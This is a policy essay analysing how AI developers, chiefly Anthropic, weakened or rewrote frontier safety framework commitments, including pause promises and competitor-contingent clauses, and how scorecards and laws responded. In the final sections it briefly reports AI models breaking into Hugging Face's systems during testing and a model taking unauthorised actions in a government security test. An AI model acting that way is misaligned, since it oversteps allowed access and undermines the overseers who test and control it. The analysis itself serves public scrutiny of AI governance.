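One security commitment supports this. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic called for plans to audit its security programme and expected them to include independent checks of its risk assessments and tests by well-known expert attackers. Anthropic removed that passage in 2026. The nearest equivalent in the compliance framework is a statement that the company's security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". That statement is easier to satisfy, but the old passage wasn't very firm either, since it mostly set out plans and expectations.

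The compliance framework's list of changes shows that Anthropic revised the thresholds three times between March and July 2026, the last time to match the voluntary policy, so the framework isn't simply a fixed legal minimum either. Readers can't verify what changed, however, because the three earlier versions are no longer on the company's portal.

If the risk of fines were a major cause of vague drafting, weakening should have become more common once SB 53 took effect. Zhu's data allow a rough test. Zhu traced commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies and recorded whether each material change made the commitment stronger or weaker. Weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in the six revisions before the law took effect and 72% in the six afterwards. Companies might have started preparing earlier, but the share also fell, from 80% to 71%, if the dividing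 line is late September 2025, when California's governor signed the law.

Companies also added more new commitments after the law took effect, 121 compared with 52 before, although Meta alone accounts for 57 of them. We would expect this pattern if the law led companies to cover more subjects without making their existing promises firmer. It doesn't suggest that the law started the weakening, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both loosened their frameworks by September 2025.

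The test has serious limits. It covers only twelve revisions, and Zhu's measure of weakening includes changes unrelated to vagueness, such as dropping a subject altogether. Zhu also used Anthropic's Claude models to help code the changes, and no other person coded them independently. The test could easily miss a modest effect of the law.

The size of the fine is another reason to doubt that it explains much. Gallagher complains that $1 million will hardly deter a company like Anthropic, whose annual revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. If so, the fine is also too small to make a company rewrite its promises. The lawyers may instead be worried about a public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules, which could hurt it much more through lawsuits, lost customers or tougher regulation.

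xAI's MASK limit is the best single case for the worry. The company set a clear number, released a model that exceeded it, and then removed the number once a law required it to follow its framework. The EU's wording is another possible reason for the change. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows the advantage of unclear wording in practice, whether or not OpenAI intended it, because the company could defend its decision by pointing to the ambiguity.

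Requiring measurable thresholds, as the EU's code does, would give companies less reason to be vague, because a vague threshold would break the rules. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, says that leaving out such details is arguably a strength of SB 53, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know the best standard. Gallagher agrees that politicians shouldn't write technical standards, but doesn't think the companies should either. One alternative is the system used in American accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules that companies must follow and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit.

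The audits in Illinois will make this question more important. From 2028, an auditor may be able to tell the public whether a developer has kept its promises, but a developer that promised very little could pass easily.

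## Why did companies weaken commitments while they were being graded?

Companies first promised to pause when the models that would trigger a pause still seemed years away. As those models came closer, keeping the promises looked like a bigger sacrifice, rivals kept racing, and no government made everyone slow down. The grades did little to hold companies to these promises, because dropping a pause commitment lowers a company's score by less than two points out of 100 on SaferAI's scale. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, and five months later the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave Anthropic's framework a higher grade than before.

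### Promises that depend on rivals

From the start, Anthropic's framework had a very narrow clause that depended on competitors' actions. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI would be useful for stopping it.

In October 2024, Anthropic widened this exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. That could happen in ordinary competition, without an emergency or a bad actor. But Anthropic promised that it would then put significant effort into persuading the American government to act.

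Other companies soon had clauses of their own.

| Date | Company | How rivals' behaviour matters |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | It may loosen restrictions in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It may lower safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Meta | Its top threshold covers only models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
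| April 2025 | OpenAI | It may lower requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | It considers how much risk its model adds to the risk from rivals' models |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | It commits to some stricter safeguards only if it has a clear lead or its rivals are strict too |

OpenAI's clause set conditions for lowering a requirement. OpenAI would first confirm that the rival's model had really changed the level of risk, and check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully add to the danger. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. One of FLI's reviewers still counted the clause as a retreat from OpenAI's earlier commitments. The version of the framework with this clause was the latest in FLI's evidence from June 2026.

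In its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it might pause work if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. It loosened the framework in version 3.0. It measured risk against what rivals' models already made possible, described its thresholds more vaguely and didn't name the responsible committees. Stelling and colleagues found only a reference to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". They also say that neither Google DeepMind nor xAI clearly justified the changes that weakened their frameworks in 2025, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the companies had learned something or wanted more freedom. Google DeepMind revised its framework again in April 2026 and strengthened more commitments than it weakened, but a reviewer in the Future of Life Institute's July edition said the company had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments.

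Meta's test was less obviously about competitors. In its first framework, Meta promised to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and the company couldn't reduce the risk. If a rival had already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta could argue that its own model enabled nothing unique. In April 2026, Meta replaced this framework with one that asks whether a catastrophe would be possible without general-purpose AI, which seems to depend less on which company releases a dangerous model first. FLI's reviewers still included Meta among the companies that had backed away from pausing.

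Anthropic widened its exception six months before OpenAI's clause and eleven months before Google DeepMind's. These dates fit equally well with the other companies copying Anthropic and with all of them responding to the same competition. The scorecards can't have been the original cause, because Anthropic widened its exception before FLI had graded anyone and about a week before SaferAI rated the new policy.

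### What Anthropic gave up

Despite the exception, the first paragraph of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. Anthropic expands on this in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admits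 that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

GovAI describes a second reason, which has more to do with honesty than competition. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have had to adopt very costly safeguards or stop. The people deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold therefore had a strong reason to conclude that it hadn't. This is a serious problem when test results are ambiguous and the decision depends on judgement.

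Anthropic changed what it would do about future models, above all by default, but did not lower any safeguard it already had. GovAI points out that under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker safeguards and adopts stricter ones if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

If Anthropic knew exactly how careful its rivals were, its old and new policies might often lead to the same decision. But it warns that it will often lack the information to judge this. The old policy required a company unsure about its rivals to stay strict, while the new one lets it proceed with the weaker safeguards. Since developers keep so much about their security and unreleased models secret, the rule for handling uncertainty could determine the outcome in most cases.

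### Anthropic's verdict on the race to the top

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it assessed how well its original theory had worked. In 2023 it had hoped the policy would influence its rivals, force its own staff to prioritise safeguards, and create agreement about when AI had become dangerous. It had also expected to need governments' help with the most demanding safeguards.

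The strongest evidence of success concerns Anthropic itself. To meet its own standard for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, the company developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic activated these protections in May 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, believes the company would not have built such strong defences without something like it. The defences required work from many departments with other priorities, and the policy made that work a shared obligation. A written promise seems to have produced a real safeguard in this case, though the pressure came from the company's own deadline and not from a grade.

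Anthropic also takes credit for influencing its rivals, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" and that some companies later built similar classifiers for biological weapons. "A few months" is generous for Google DeepMind, whose framework came out about eight months after Anthropic's and only days before the Seoul summit. As the clauses above show, having a similar framework didn't stop a company from loosening it.

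The thresholds were more disappointing. Anthropic had expected that a model reaching one would give it a clear signal to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing a test of knowledge doesn't prove that a model would help someone build a weapon. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

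When Anthropic could not rule out that a model was dangerous, it treated the model as dangerous and added the safeguards. That was cautious, but "we can't rule it out" is a weak argument for making every other company do the same. Meanwhile, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also cites a RAND report that describes the most demanding level of security, meant to stop the world's most capable hackers, as "currently not possible". The company says it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

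Anthropic's chief executive still believes in the race to the top, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks it works through hiring. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name a practice or a company, so outsiders can't check this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to fit in, which would give rivals a false impression of what matters to recruits.

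Mowshowitz's larger objection is that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". Amodei says a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If the best current practice isn't good enough, Anthropic may be hurrying everyone towards more dangerous models while encouraging safeguards that wouldn't contain them.

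### What replaced the pause

Anthropic replaced its single plan with two. One lists what the company intends to do whatever its rivals do, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two plans differ most clearly on models that could help a well-funded team invent a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that it won't significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, which would probably require security that can resist government hackers. Anthropic itself promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, apply them to more kinds of dangerous requests, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

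It also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. These reports cover the overall danger from all of Anthropic's public models and some that it uses only internally, unlike the documents that developers publish with a new model. Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it goes ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument is a major reason for going ahead, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board.

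Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand a review. GovAI thinks the reports are valuable but notes that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

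Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments. The goals are supposed to be ambitious but achievable. Anthropic (2026) announced on 2 April, 37 days after version 3.0 took effect, that it had already completed two. One was to launch research projects on unusually strong security, and the other was to write an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than making it work, though Anthropic has since replaced the security goal with more detailed ones. The company added a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development in an October update, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

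Anthropic didn't rule out pausing. It clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and the July version has three commitments that depend on competitors:

- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead** with a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
- **If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards**, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay until it can.
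- **If any competitor has a significantly better safeguard** that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first two commitments sound like a promise to pause, but they leave out the most likely situation. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and one rival is careful while the other is not. The first commitment wouldn't apply because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and the second wouldn't apply because one rival is careless. Anthropic would have to consider copying the careful rival's cheaper safeguards, but it wouldn't have promised any delay.

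### Was it a broken promise?

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the damage went beyond Anthropic. In their view, "all the developers" could apply their rules less strictly if competitors did. The institute thinks this encourages a collective race to the bottom.

Other critics felt that Anthropic had broken its word. Semafor reported that a board member had defended the new version as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". According to one critic, Anthropic employees had repeatedly used the same image to explain why people could trust the company. Others said that people had made career decisions because of the commitment. These critics argue that a commitment isn't a real promise if the company can rewrite it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

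Karnofsky replies that he wanted such policies to push companies into building safeguards and to give regulators something to copy. He says that persuading companies to pause voluntarily was never a main goal, and that exceptions for reckless competitors were part of the idea from the beginning. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He also disputes that the company can change the policy whenever it likes, pointing out that he began arguing for this revision a year before it happened.

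Karnofsky is right that the commitment was conditional as written. But Anthropic stated it at the front of the policy and, as GovAI notes, put the exception in a footnote. Most readers would reasonably have thought the commitment was unconditional. Anthropic benefited from that impression for more than two years, during which raters also gave it credit for a pause commitment.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI were at first quite negative about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because they think candour is better than a promise the company won't keep. They also agree with Anthropic that one company can't solve the problem alone.

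They still see a loss, because releasing a dangerous model in breach of a public promise would have caused a scandal and perhaps led regulators to intervene. Releasing one after admitting in a long report that the risk is too high probably wouldn't. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals. They argue that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it really believes that only regulation can solve the problem.

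GovAI underrates the second option, which was to keep the promise until Anthropic needed the exception. Anthropic would then have had to tell the public, at the most important moment, that it was going ahead because a rival was being reckless. Karnofsky has said that waiting would not obviously have been wrong. The main argument against waiting is that Anthropic would have been tempted to play down its test results in the meantime. Whether it was right to give up the promise early depends mostly on how strong that temptation was, which outsiders can't easily judge.

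### How conditions lower standards, and how they could raise them

Competitor-contingent clauses can, by themselves, pull standards down to the level of the weakest company, but no further. Suppose three companies have filters that stop 90%, 80% and 70% of skilled attempts to misuse their models, and each may weaken its filter to the level of its weakest rival. The first two can drop to 70%, but the third has no weaker rival to match, so it must stay where it is.

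The problem gets worse if the companies can't see each other's safeguards. Suppose each assumes that its rivals' filters are 10 percentage points weaker than they are. All three are now at 70%, but each thinks the others are at 60% and drops to match. In the next round, they drop to 50%. Nobody has acted in bad faith, and each can cite its rivals as the reason. Better information about safeguards would stop this decline, and public scorecards could in principle supply some of it.

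OpenAI's clause is safer than the one in the example because OpenAI promises to stay stricter than the rival. If two companies had that rule, the less strict one could never use it, and the stricter one could only relax to a level just above its rival's. But OpenAI itself would judge how strict its rival was.

A different problem with measuring risk against rivals' models is that total risk can grow even if every company follows its own rule. Suppose existing models create a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and every developer releases a model only if it adds no more than 0.1 percentage points. Ten such releases could raise the risk to 2%. The rule would allow this because each company would measure its model against a background that already included the earlier releases. Stelling and colleagues warn about this kind of collective weakening.

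The reasoning behind these clauses has some merit. If anyone can already download a model that gives the same dangerous help, one company's refusal to provide it protects people much less. The clauses are easier to defend for a danger that is already widely available than for a new one that only a few companies are about to create.

Anthropic's matching commitment works in the opposite direction. If all three companies had it and the best filter cost each of them about the same, the two with weaker filters would have to try to raise them to 90%. Because the commitment applies to each safeguard separately, a company could learn from different rivals on different safeguards. If every company did this for every provision in its framework, they would all move towards SaferAI's peer ceiling. Matching would also ease the problem in the two-company example, since a company that expects its rival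 to copy a safeguard risks losing less business by adopting it first.

The commitment exempts costly safeguards and requires strong evidence that a rival's safeguard is better, which is hard to get because of secrecy. One company matching its rivals also can't start an upward spiral by itself. FLI's July 2026 account of the other developers' frameworks mentions only clauses that could loosen safeguards.

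### The pauses that nobody had promised

Anthropic paused some AI training within months of saying that a unilateral pause wouldn't help. OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks in August 2026, after several of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then revealed a pause of several weeks. The pause followed two incidents. In one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test.

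On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using it to help develop more capable ones. Amodei said the company could extend the training delay if its safety and security hadn't improved enough by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

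Anthropic's pause is awkward for both sides of the dispute. GovAI's authors had worried less about the lost commitment partly because they thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. Critics feared that without the commitment it would carry on. Anthropic did pause, at a time it chose and without a rule that required it.

The delays also slightly weaken the claim that a company can't slow down alone. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But a few weeks is much shorter than the pause the old policy might have required, which could have lasted until researchers solved problems they don't yet know how to solve.

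The summer pauses followed alarming incidents and an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build a way to slow development. Nolan wrote in September that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be competing to look the most concerned about safety, as long as they didn't slow down enough to lose customers. That resembles a race to the top, but the incidents and employees appear to have started it, and nothing suggests that the July grades did.

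A pause at a company's discretion is still a poor substitute for a commitment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. The companies say they want this too. Anthropic argued in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI said that democratic governments must set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. FLI objected that the companies' calls for a pause were so conditional that no company had to move first. The autumn delays partly answer that objection, because a company did move first.

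### A higher grade for a weaker promise

In the same edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute raised Anthropic's framework grade to B- and told the company to restore its earlier commitment on pausing. The framework's other strengths may have outweighed the loss of that commitment.

Most of what the reviewers praised wasn't new. They credited Anthropic with having an executive responsible for the policy, outside checks on whether it follows its own procedures, and external reviews of its risk reports. Anthropic had promised the executive in 2023, and the version of the policy that SaferAI scored at 34% already included the outside checks. Only the external reviews were new in version 3.0, and Anthropic doesn't have to commission one until a model reaches a very high threshold or the trust asks for it. Anthropic had started pilot reviews before it had to, which may have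 impressed the panel.

The higher grade is easier to defend if the reviewers never believed that Anthropic would pause. The rubric that Alaga and colleagues proposed gives less credit for a promise that the company is unlikely to keep. On that view, Anthropic gave up a promise of little value and gained a useful reporting system. SaferAI grades only the text, so it can't take into account whether a company is likely to keep its promises.

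In either case, the grade gave Anthropic no reason to regret the decision. Its rivals could see that a company might drop its best-known safety commitment, explain the decision well and still come first. A rater could discourage this by listing, next to each company's grade, the commitments it has dropped since the last edition. Readers would then see the dropped commitments even if credit for a new report or committee kept the average up. The list would also have shown that Google DeepMind and xAI weakened their frameworks without the kind of explanation Anthropic gave.
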